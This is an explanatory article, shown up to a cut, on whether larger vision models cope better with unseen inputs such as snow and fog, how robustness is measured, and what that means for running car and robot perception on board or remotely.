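# Why larger models may generalise better to unseen inputs, and what that implies for choosing where a model runs

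## What are unseen inputs, and why would they affect where a model runs?

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that takes an image from a car's camera and returns a box around each person in it. Engineers train it on hand-labelled images, and most images in the large driving datasets show clear days. In heavy snow, the camera's images look different, with flakes in front of the lens, white ground where the kerb was, and people in hoods. The network still returns boxes, but it misses more people. A larger network might miss fewer, but it might also be too large for the car's computer. It would then have to run elsewhere and send its results to the car over a mobile connection. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much better a larger network does on images unlike its training data, and on the drawbacks of relying on a mobile connection.

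Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, measured a milder version of this case. They trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes from a driving dataset called BDD100K, then tested them on ACDC, a dataset of scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five, found 55% of the labelled people in clear weather, 47% in snow and 36% at night. The snow test has only 496 images, and because they come from a different dataset, the cameras and streets may have changed along with the weather. The study has no clear-weather ACDC images that would separate these effects. Heavy snow is also rare in the usual training data. *SnowyLane* (2025), a study of lane detection, notes that datasets such as BDD100K contain few images of falling snow and none of snow-covered roads.

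Two of the five detectors, the small YOLOv8n and the medium YOLOv8m, come from one family and differ mainly in size. In snow, the medium model found 48% of people and the small one 39%. The medium model scored higher on people in snow than the small one did in clear weather. But it lost a slightly larger share of its clear-weather score, about 11% against 9%. So the larger model did better in snow but was no better at keeping its clear-weather score, a distinction researchers try to capture with a measure called effective robustness.

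### Two ways for an input to be unseen

An in-distribution input comes from the same source and conditions as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source or different conditions, such as new weather, a new city or an unknown kind of object. People call OOD inputs "unseen" for short, which is a little misleading because every test image is new to the model. A new photograph of a sunny street in a city that the training data covers is still in-distribution. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) writes the OOD condition as D_train ≠ D_test, where D is the probability distribution that the inputs come from. The difference between the two distributions is the distribution shift. For robots, the task can also shift, as can the physics of whatever the robot is handling.

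Whether an input is unseen therefore depends on the model. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in places like Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, which provided snow data to train the company's software. Conditions in Detroit, where Waymo and Tesla are both bringing robotaxis according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), are therefore less likely to be unseen for that software than for a detector trained only in sunshine. Collecting more data is the obvious alternative to building a larger model, and it does work. *SnowyLane* cites earlier research in which training on bad-weather images significantly improved camera-based detection. It works less well for conditions nobody has managed to collect data on. Waymo mentions the once-in-a-century snow that fell on New Orleans, an event it now prepares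 for in simulation. If larger models do generalise better, the improvement would matter most in conditions like that.

Inputs can fall outside the training distribution in two ways, which *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) calls by their standard names, covariate shift and semantic shift. If x is the image and y is its correct label, a covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(x), but not the correct label for a given image, P(y|x). For example, a person in snow is still labelled as a person. In a semantic shift, y takes a value that never appeared in the training data.

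The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested have only four classes (car, bus, truck and person), so they have no correct label for a loose horse on the road. The most a larger network with the same classes can do is avoid confidently labelling the horse a car. Vehicles will encounter both new kinds of object and changed conditions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists new types of road user alongside changed weather and unfamiliar street layouts. Evidence that larger models handle snow better does not show that they handle new kinds of object better.

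### Size, computation and the score

Model size is the number of parameters in a network, the numbers that training adjusts. Computation per input is the amount of arithmetic the network needs for one image, and it can grow a lot while model size stays the same. For example, a convolutional network, the usual kind in object detection, applies the same small set of parameters at every position in the image, so doubling the image's height and width roughly quadruples the arithmetic without adding any parameters.

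EfficientDet, a family of object detectors in graded sizes, shows how much models can differ in size and computation. *Bandwidth Allocation for Cloud-Augmented Autonomous Driving* (Schafhalter, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2025) lists 3.9 million parameters and 2.5 billion operations per image for the smallest member, and 77 million parameters and 410 billion operations for the largest. The largest therefore has about 20 times the parameters but needs more than 160 times the computation, partly because the larger members take larger images. *Managing Bandwidth* (2024) gives 512 pixels a side for the smallest and 1,536 for one of the largest, so a distant pedestrian 10 pixels tall in the smaller image is 30 pixels tall in the larger one. If only the larger detector finds that pedestrian, its extra parameters may explain only part of the difference.

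Memory bandwidth, a third quantity, is the rate at which a chip can move numbers from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A detector reuses each parameter many times per image, so arithmetic tends to limit its speed. Models that produce their output piece by piece, as chatbots do, have to read their parameters again for every piece, which leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. *Can the Cloud Drive?* (Parsa, Han and Choi, 2026) finds that memory bandwidth limits the speed of the newest driving models, which use a language model to turn camera images into driving actions, even on data-centre chips. However, *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, tested a robot model that works by generating video of the predicted future and found that arithmetic was the limit. A model can therefore be "too big for the car"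 because the car's chip has too little memory bandwidth, does arithmetic too slowly, or lacks the memory to hold the model's parameters.

The standard score for detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. It takes a few steps to build:

- A returned box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the labelled box well enough. The overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The version called mAP50 asks for at least 0.5.
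- Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. Each box carries a confidence, and an engineer who accepts less confident boxes generally gains recall and loses precision.
- Average precision condenses that whole trade-off into one number for one class. The mean over all classes is mAP, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

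COCO, a widely used test set of everyday photographs, averages over ten overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so COCO scores look lower than mAP50 scores and the two should not be compared directly. A car also has to act on boxes above one chosen confidence threshold, whereas mAP averages over all thresholds. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises research on bad-weather detection for usually reporting mAP and leaving out how the detector performs at the threshold it would use in practice. A single averaged score hides the trade-off in the snow results above. YOLO11m's precision for people rose from 0.75 to 0.81 in snow while its recall fell, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more pedestrians.

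### Where a model can run

The smallest device that can run a neural network is a microcontroller, the cheap chip inside a doorbell or a sensor. It uses little power, needs no cooling and sits beside the sensor, but it can run only tiny models. A phone can run much larger ones, limited by its battery and by how much heat it can shed without a fan.

The on-board computer of the vehicle or robot that acts on the model's output has more resources, but still far fewer than a server. In a car, it has to share limited power and cooling and survive years of vibration, and it adds to the price of every vehicle sold. *Managing Bandwidth* notes that in 2024 one top data-centre processor cost about $40,000 and a new Tesla about $30,000. Cars also stay on the road for a long time, so hardware chosen today may have to run the models of ten years from now. Robots that carry their own battery are more constrained.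 Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, measured the workload of mobile robots that handle objects and found that the smaller on-board processors could not run all of it, while the larger ones drained the battery several hours sooner. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a current data-centre chip alone would draw more power than the rest of a humanoid robot.

A remote model runs outside the device, which reaches it over a network. It may run on a nearby server, in a factory's own equipment room or beside a mobile mast, with mains power, proper cooling and only a short wireless hop to the device. Or it may run in a data centre, which is farther away but has the newest hardware and the most of it. A large part of the appeal is that remote hardware can be shared. Private cars are parked for roughly 95% of the day, as Parsa and colleagues point out, and an expensive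 chip in each of them would be idle for that time too, whereas a shared chip can serve whoever is driving. Larger models also have more to gain from running remotely. *RRTO* (2025), which describes a system for moving a robot's models onto a server, reports smaller improvements for models with fewer parameters.

Robot makers have not settled on where to run their models. According to Chiam and colleagues, the company Figure runs its model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs its model on a data-centre processor. Chiam and colleagues expect most builders of large models to eventually combine the two, with heavy planning in the data centre and fast control on the robot.

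### The argument in five premises

For cars, the case for remote computation owes most to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, proposed sending some of a car's sensor data to larger models in the cloud while a smaller model on board keeps working in case no answer comes. A year later *Managing Bandwidth* went further and argued that self-driving cars "can, and must" rely on the cloud. Combined with the idea that larger models cope better with unseen inputs, the argument runs like this:

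1. Larger models are more accurate on unseen inputs than smaller ones.
2. Size itself contributes to this, and not only the extra data, better training or sharper images that tend to come with it.
3. The gain in accuracy matters for safety.
4. The larger model cannot run on board within the deadline (the longest time allowed between sensing and a usable result), even after compression has made it cheaper to run.
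5. A remote copy can answer within the deadline, and reliably enough.

Therefore some perception should run remotely.

The second premise matters in practice because if the advantage of large models came from their training data or their sharper images, a manufacturer could try giving the same data and images to a small model and keep everything in the car. The Berkeley work supports the third premise less well than its tone suggests. *Managing Bandwidth* uses accuracy as a stand-in for usefulness to the car, and acknowledges in a footnote that nobody can yet predict how much any one component improves the driving. On the fourth, it argues only briefly against shrinking the model. It says that compression usually reduces accuracy and that a compressed model can still be too big or too slow, but gives no measurements for either claim. The Berkeley group did most of its own measuring on the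 fifth premise, including during a drive through San Francisco with a 5G hotspot.

Neither paper tested the first premise. The 2023 paper takes its accuracy figure, a gain of about 3 points of average precision, from the published COCO results of a detector called DETR. It then runs three crash scenarios in a driving simulator. A larger detector made the difference in only one, where a motorcycle was stopped at the back of a traffic jam. The remote model in that scenario was faster as well as more accurate, so it is hard to isolate the benefit of accuracy. When a car ran a red light, no choice of detector prevented the crash, but sharing positions between vehicles did. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the benefit came from an escape route that the cloud had worked out in advance.

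*Managing Bandwidth* also uses COCO scores as evidence. The best EfficientDet model that meets its deadline on car hardware scores 40.2 mAP, and one that needs a data centre scores 51.2. The gap is large, but it was measured on everyday photographs rather than on roads in bad weather. The paper mentions distribution shift only near the end, as a reason to keep adjusting which models get the available bandwidth. Its suggested remedy is to switch to models specialised for conditions such as night driving, which is different from using a larger model.

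In a 2025 follow-up that is closer to real driving, Schafhalter and colleagues retrain EfficientDet on the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving scenes. They include examples of a pedestrian at middle distance whom the on-board model misses and a larger one detects. But the training and test scenes come from the same collection, perhaps split at random, so the test is in-distribution. Both this paper and its 2024 predecessor list poor weather and construction zones among the unsolved problems of self-driving, but neither reports how its larger detectors perform in them.

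## How is robustness to unseen inputs measured?

Researchers use at least six measures that fit the phrase "degrades more gracefully", and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In snow, for example, the medium YOLOv8 detector found more people than the small one but lost a slightly larger share of its clear-weather score, so an engineer could say that either model degrades more gracefully.

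### Measures that need only two scores

Most of this research uses image classifiers, networks that give one label to a whole image, because their accuracy is simply the share of labels that are right. Let A_ID be a model's accuracy on in-distribution inputs and A_OOD its accuracy on OOD inputs, both as fractions. Four measures need nothing else:

- OOD accuracy is A_OOD itself.
- The accuracy drop is A_ID − A_OOD, in percentage points.
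- The relative drop is (A_ID − A_OOD) / A_ID, the share of its accuracy that the model loses.
- The growth in error rate is (1 − A_OOD) / (1 − A_ID), the factor by which errors become more frequent.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which accuracy and robustness rank two models differently. Under a distribution shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate both before and after the shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first, and its errors become 2.4 times as frequent, compared with 1.25 times. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

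A buyer should still prefer the second model. A model that guesses at random gets a perfect result on the accuracy drop, the relative drop and the growth in error rate, because its accuracy stays at chance on any test set. OOD accuracy is the right measure for choosing between two models for a snowy road. The other measures help show whether a model is robust to change beyond being good at its task. That robustness would be most valuable in conditions that nobody has test images for.

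### Corruption error

Some shifts are harder than others, which makes raw scores difficult to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, dealt with this by comparing every model with the same older one. They started from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged its test images in 15 ways, including fog, snow, motion blur and noise, at five severities each. Their reference model was AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E_s is a model's error rate at severity s and E_0 its error rate on undamaged images, then for each kind of damage:

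- corruption error = Σ E_s(model) / Σ E_s(AlexNet)
- relative corruption error = Σ [E_s(model) − E_0(model)] / Σ [E_s(AlexNet) − E_0(AlexNet)]

The sums run over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich then average over the 15 kinds of damage and express the result as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on both measures. Corruption error compares how often the models are wrong on damaged images, and relative corruption error compares how much accuracy they lose when the images are damaged.

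Progress after AlexNet looks different on the two scores. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged images, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its corruption error was 76.7, a clear improvement, but its relative corruption error was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed. However, the relative score favours AlexNet in one respect, because AlexNet started at 56.5% accuracy and so had less accuracy to lose than ResNet-50, which started at 76.1%. Later and larger networks improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, had a relative corruption error of 80.1, against 88.6 for the smaller ResNeXt-50.

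*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) still uses relative corruption error, applying it to more than 40 classifiers on generated images in which snow, fog or an artistic style grows gradually stronger. The ranking of the models can change with the strength of the shift. When the shift was towards a painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals at low strengths and worse at high ones. The benchmark therefore also records the failure point, the lowest strength at which a model mislabels a given image. In snow, failures built up gradually, whereas most failures in the cartoon style came at about the same strength. An average over severities hides this kind of difference, but a car's designers would want to know whether a network fails in light snow or only in a blizzard.

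Dünkel and colleagues also found that larger models tend to have lower relative corruption error, but they attribute part of this to higher in-distribution accuracy. This suggests that subtracting the error rate on undamaged images does not fully remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy. Removing it requires knowing what OOD accuracy is normal for a model with a given in-distribution accuracy.

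### The line that most models follow

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of that relationship. Earlier researchers had noticed a pattern when they re-collected well-known test sets, and Miller and colleagues checked how widely it holds. They used more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the first, tested each on both, and plotted one point per model, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. On many shifts, the points fell very nearly on a straight line.

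The line is straightest after a probit transform of both accuracies. The probit of an accuracy is the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Going from 84% to 97.7% then counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. The transform is useful because accuracy stops at 100%, and a straight line through raw percentages would eventually run past that limit. The probit has no upper limit. The trend then takes the form

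probit(A_OOD) = a × probit(A_ID) + b

with a slope a and an intercept b that depend on the shift.

R² measures how well a line fits, and is 1 if every point lies on it. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.996. ImageNet-V2 is a second test set whose makers followed the original procedure as closely as they could, so the shift is mild. Taori and colleagues cite research finding that people do about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the new photographs are not simply harder. The fit was also close for small images with artificial fog (0.990) and for satellite images from later years (0.984). It was looser for images from wildlife cameras in new places, at 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch. On a few shifts, such as tissue images from a new hospital, there was no clear line. Miller and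 colleagues propose a simplified mathematical model that reproduces the line and some of the exceptions.

Miller and colleagues also varied model size directly, together with other settings, within several families of models. They trained these models on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested them on a re-collected version. Changing the size moved a model along the line without changing the line itself, and R² stayed at 0.99. Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, had the same effect. They got the same result on four other shifts, including fog and satellite images.

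This supports the first premise of the argument for remote computation, since larger models that are more accurate on familiar inputs are also more accurate on unseen ones. It gives less support to the view that size helps with unseen inputs beyond raising accuracy on familiar ones. Where the line holds, a small model that reaches the same in-distribution accuracy through better training should do as well in fog as a large one. A manufacturer then has to determine whether a small model can reach that accuracy.

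### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues had turned this trend into a measure a year earlier. If β(A_ID) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with in-distribution accuracy A_ID, then

effective robustness = A_OOD − β(A_ID)

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it does better on unseen inputs than expected from its ordinary accuracy. The line was fitted to 78 standard models out of a collection of 204, after transforming each accuracy A with the logit, ln(A / (1 − A)), which works much like the probit. Changing only the architecture rarely moved a model far above the line. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) applies a similar correction to language models, using regression to remove the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results on two out-of-distribution test sets.

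Suppose the line for some shift is probit(A_OOD) = 0.9 × probit(A_ID) − 0.4, and a small and a large model both lie exactly on it. The small model has an in-distribution accuracy of 76%, whose probit is 0.706. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.4 gives 0.236, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 59.3%. The large model has an in-distribution accuracy of 88%, whose probit is 1.175, and the same steps give 0.658, or an OOD accuracy of 74.5%.

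| Measure (illustrative) | Small model | Large model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 59.3% | 74.5% | Large |
| Accuracy drop | 16.7 points | 13.5 points | Large |
| Relative drop | 22% | 15% | Large |
| Growth in error rate | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | Small |
| Relative corruption error, with the small model as reference | 100 | 81 | Large |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 | Neither |

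The large model loses fewer points of accuracy, but its error rate grows by a larger factor because it started lower. Neither model has any effective robustness, since both lie on the same line. A paper that reports only one of these measures can therefore make the large model look more robust, less robust or no different.

The accuracy drop is particularly easy to misread because it widens and then narrows as models improve. On this line, a model at 50% accuracy drops 15.5 points, the small model drops 16.7, and a model at 95% drops 9. Someone who studied only weak models could therefore conclude that better models lose more, and someone who studied only strong models could conclude that they lose less, even though all the models fall on the same line.

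Real lines can be similar to this one. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. On that line, the small model's accuracy would fall to 64.0% and the large model's to 78.9%. The large model would again lose fewer points (9.1 against 12.0), but its error rate would grow by a larger factor (1.8 against 1.5).

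Zero effective robustness is no reason to reject the large model, which in the illustrative example labels 15 more of every 100 unseen images correctly. High effective robustness can also accompany low OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to withstand deliberately altered images, and on one set of video frames these averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But for the ResNet-50 versions, OOD accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than without the special training. Their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that their OOD accuracy, though poor, was still higher than predicted. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of the modified model minus that of the original.

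### Which test set and which line?

Effective robustness depends on the choice of in-distribution test, which is a problem when comparing models with different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions and had been trained on captioned photographs from a collection called YFCC. The CLIP models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet classifiers seemed more robust when the test was drawn from YFCC. Each group scores lower on the test that does not match its training data. This lowers the OOD accuracy predicted for that group, so its actual OOD accuracy looks better by comparison.

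Shi and colleagues predicted OOD accuracy from both in-distribution tests, fitting a plane instead of the line Taori and colleagues used. This nearly eliminated the apparent advantage. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points to zero. The same problem would arise when comparing a small on-board model trained on a carmaker's own footage with a large remote model trained on web images. The correction needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it does not work directly for models whose makers keep that data private.

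For object detectors, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, define effective robustness with mAP. They collected 6,782 images of the COCO object classes in bad weather and in forms such as paintings, cartoons and sketches. From a fit to 11 classic detectors they derived this formula:

effective robustness = OOD mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, scored 37.4 mAP on COCO and 16.4 on the new images, a relative drop of 56% and an effective robustness of −0.4. Deformable DETR, a successor to the DETR detector in the Berkeley group's 2023 paper, scored 44.5 and 18.5, with an effective robustness of −1.5. Deformable DETR was more accurate on the unseen images but had lower effective robustness.

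The formula has no intercept or probit transform, so it stays close to the relative drop, and a detector gets a positive value exactly when it loses less than 55% of its COCO score. If the true trend is curved or does not pass through zero, more accurate detectors could land above or below the line for that reason alone. A small positive value for a large detector is therefore weaker evidence of extra robustness than the same value on the ImageNet-V2 line, which fits tightly.

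### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Each of these measures needs labelled OOD images, and those are often what an engineer lacks. A fleet can record thousands of hours of snow, but someone still has to mark the pedestrians. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate a classifier's OOD accuracy from unlabelled images, based on how often different networks agree:

1. Take several neural networks trained on the same data, a labelled in-distribution test set and a set of unlabelled OOD images.
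2. For each pair of networks, calculate the share of in-distribution images to which both give the same label, and then the same share for the OOD images.
3. Apply the probit transform to these shares and fit a straight line through the pairs.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use its slope and intercept to convert each network's in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

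The last step works because, on the shifts where accuracy follows a line, agreement between networks follows almost the same line. This is surprising because two networks can agree on a wrong answer, and Baek and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The match also seems to occur only in neural networks. For ImageNet-V2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, it gives an estimated ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 66.0%, about two points above the 64.0% from the accuracy line.

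A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the OOD images, was off by 2.1 points on average for ImageNet-V2 and 1.3 for artificial snow. Where accuracy follows no clear line, as with the wildlife cameras and the tissue images, the average error was about 5 points. The agreement points scatter there too, so an engineer can see from unlabelled data that the estimate is unreliable. Snapshots of one network at different stages of its training can replace the collection of separate networks, and gave errors of 2 to 4 points. Applying the method to a pedestrian detector would take some adaptation, starting with a rule for when two sets of boxes agree.

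Later tests on a wider range of data were less encouraging. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free estimators on 29 OOD datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each estimator by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimator puts the models in the right order of accuracy and −1 when it reverses that order. Many estimators did well on artificially damaged images, but most did worse on natural shifts. The agreement method scored 0.996 on ImageNet-V2 but only 0.51 on the wildlife camera images. On the tissue images it scored −0.64, which means it tended to rank less accurate models higher.

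Yu and colleagues also compared two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger vision transformer ViT-B/16, on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Most of the estimators were less accurate for the larger one. The exception uses labelled familiar images to set a confidence threshold, then estimates accuracy as the share of new images above it. The comparison covers one dataset and two networks that differ in design as well as size, so it is weak evidence that size is the problem. If the pattern holds more widely, a large model's advantage on unseen inputs will be hardest to confirm in conditions where nobody has labels.

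Newer estimators are more accurate but still make errors. *ALSA* (2025) describes one whose error stayed below 10 points on every dataset in its main comparison, whereas the older methods exceeded 10 points on at least one. Even an error somewhat below 10 points could hide much of the 15-point gap between the two models in the illustrative example. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that earlier methods are weak because they rely on the outputs of the model under test, which become biased under distribution shift. It adds a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, as a second source of evidence. A carmaker could run this kind of check on recorded footage in a data centre, where the large model would not have to run in real time.

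## Do larger vision models hold up better on unseen inputs?

Larger models usually score higher on unseen inputs than smaller models of the same design. Whether they also lose less accuracy when moving from familiar to unseen inputs depends on the task and the measure. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers can test in large numbers. Object detectors and driving models are closer to what a car runs, but the evidence on the effect of their size covers only a few pairs and small families of models.

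### Image classifiers

To test classifiers on shifts that grow gradually, Dünkel and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small add-on that changes the picture, for example by putting a school bus in heavy snow. Increasing the add-on's effect in steps produces roughly the same scene with the shift at five strengths. Six shifts are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms, and the other eight are styles such as cartoons, tattoos and sculptures. A filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, leaving about 192,000 images. In a user study, about 1% of these still failed to show it.

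Five vision transformers from one family, DeiT-3, are the most useful of the benchmark's more than 40 classifiers for judging the effect of size. They range from about 22 million to 630 million parameters. The table gives their relative corruption error, on a scale where AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better.

| DeiT-3 model | Relative corruption error | Accuracy with no shift | Accuracy at the strongest shift |
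|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.747 | 92% | 77% |
| Medium | 0.758 | 92% | 78% |
| Base | 0.610 | 91% | 79% |
| Large | 0.574 | 91% | 80% |
| Huge | 0.582 | 92% | 81% |

Most of the improvement in relative corruption error comes between the medium and base models, and the huge model does no better than the large one. Accuracy at the strongest shift rises more steadily, by about one percentage point with each step up in size. The huge model has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the small one and gets 4 more images right in every 100.

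To see how much of this gain comes from larger models being better classifiers in general, Dünkel and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between model size and OOD accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy. For DeiT-3 it was −0.358, so among models with the same in-distribution accuracy, the larger ones would tend to do slightly worse on OOD inputs. They conclude that higher in-distribution accuracy explains the improvement, not the extra parameters.

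Given the table, this conclusion looks a little too strong. All five models label 91% or 92% of the unshifted images correctly, but the larger ones lose less accuracy when the shift is applied. The unshifted images may be too easy to show which model is the better classifier. Five models are also very few for this kind of calculation, especially when size and accuracy tend to rise together.

In other families in the benchmark, robustness improved less consistently with size. ResNets are an older family of convolutional networks, named by their number of layers. Their relative corruption error fell from 0.954 for ResNet-18 to 0.790 for ResNet-152, but ResNet-34 did as well as ResNet-101, and ResNet-50 did almost as badly as ResNet-18. At the strongest shift, all five had accuracies between 72% and 75%, and ResNet-34 had the highest. In DINOv2, a family that learns from images without labels,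 the error fell from 0.639 for the small model to 0.349 for the large one, then rose to 0.431 for the giant one.

Training and design made at least as much difference as size. A standard vision transformer scored 0.926, while DeiT-3 base, which is about the same size but has a more modern training recipe, scored 0.610. That gap is wider than the gap between any two sizes of DeiT-3. VMamba, a different architecture of about the same size, scored 0.574. This matched DeiT-3 large, which has more than three times as many parameters. A manufacturer whose on-board computer can fit only a base-sized model could gain as much from a better architecture as from tripling the model's size.

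### Earlier studies of classifiers

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Djolonga, Yung and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model size from those of training data and training time. They compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which has twice as many layers and is three times as wide. They pre-trained both networks on between 1 million and 13 million images, for several lengths of time, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution tests included re-collected photographs, artificially damaged images, objects in unusual poses and video frames.

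With the same data and training time, the larger network could cut the error rate by 5–20%. For a network that mislabels 40 of every 100 unseen images, that would mean 2 to 8 fewer mistakes. The benefit generally grew with more training data. With less data, the larger network could do worse than the smaller one if trained for too long.

Djolonga and colleagues also pasted cut-out objects onto uncluttered backgrounds and varied their position, size and angle. The larger network's accuracy depended less on all three. Across their wider set of 39 models, increasing model size and training data together improved out-of-distribution accuracy much more than accuracy on ImageNet.

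In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected new datasets to test several hypotheses about robustness from earlier research. Djolonga and colleagues describe the resulting evidence as both positive and negative. One of the datasets, ImageNet-R, shows ImageNet objects in other visual forms and inspired the eight style shifts in the benchmark by Dünkel and colleagues.

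The broadest comparison of sizes came two years later, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 100 pre-trained models with 3 million to 600 million parameters, using over 120,000 hours of GPU time. They fine-tuned each model on datasets that show the same classes in several styles or from several sources, and held back one style or source for testing. In the PACS dataset, for example, the models learned seven classes from cartoons, photographs and sketches, then had to recognise them in works of art.

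In almost every architecture, larger models made fewer errors on the unseen images. The error rate fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling removed roughly the same number of errors. On that trend, going from 300 million to 600 million parameters helps about as much as going from 3 million to 6 million. This favours on-board computers to some extent, because the early doublings need little enough computing power to run in a car, and a data centre would add only the last few.

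The largest improvement was on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an OOD accuracy of 62.7%, and the best specialised training algorithm raised that to 64.7%. A large vision transformer with ordinary training reached 87.4%, but it was also pre-trained on more data, so size explains only part of the difference. Naganuma and colleagues report OOD accuracy rather than effective robustness. They also found that OOD accuracy closely followed in-distribution accuracy once in-distribution accuracy was high enough, so the larger models may haveEDIT had higher OOD accuracy only because their in-distribution accuracy was higher.

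The study also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. To calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE, the researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and average the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident about half of the images and gets 80% of them right. It is 60% confident about the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0, or 5 percentage points.

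On unseen images, the ECE also fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Earlier researchers had found the opposite on familiar images, where modern deep networks were more overconfident than small, old ones. Better calibration would help a car that acts only on detections above a chosen confidence, because its confidence scores would better reflect how often its detections are correct in unfamiliar conditions. But a low ECE is useful only alongside high accuracy. Naganuma and colleagues warn that even a model that guesses at random can have a low ECE.

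Some architectures did not follow the trend, including VGG, an old convolutional design, and MLP-Mixer. EfficientNets did worse on unseen images than their ImageNet accuracy suggested. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that EfficientNets overfit to ImageNet because an automated search picked their components for high validation scores. EfficientDet, the detector family in the Berkeley group's argument for remote computation, uses EfficientNets as backbones, but the weakness may not carry over to detection. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the second-smallest EfficientDet had an effective robustness of +3.86, well above that of a standard Faster R-CNN.

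### Object detectors

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the 15 kinds of artificial damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich to three detection datasets. On COCO, they tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones, as well as detectors that combined the smallest of these backbones with a more sophisticated head (the part of a detector that turns the backbone's features into boxes and labels).

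| Detector and backbone | mAP on clean images | mAP on damaged images | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, wider ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
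| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |

With all four backbones, Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points. Michaelis and colleagues call this a fixed penalty, and they found it for every kind of damage except blur. If c is the penalty, then

mAP on damaged images ≈ mAP on clean images − c

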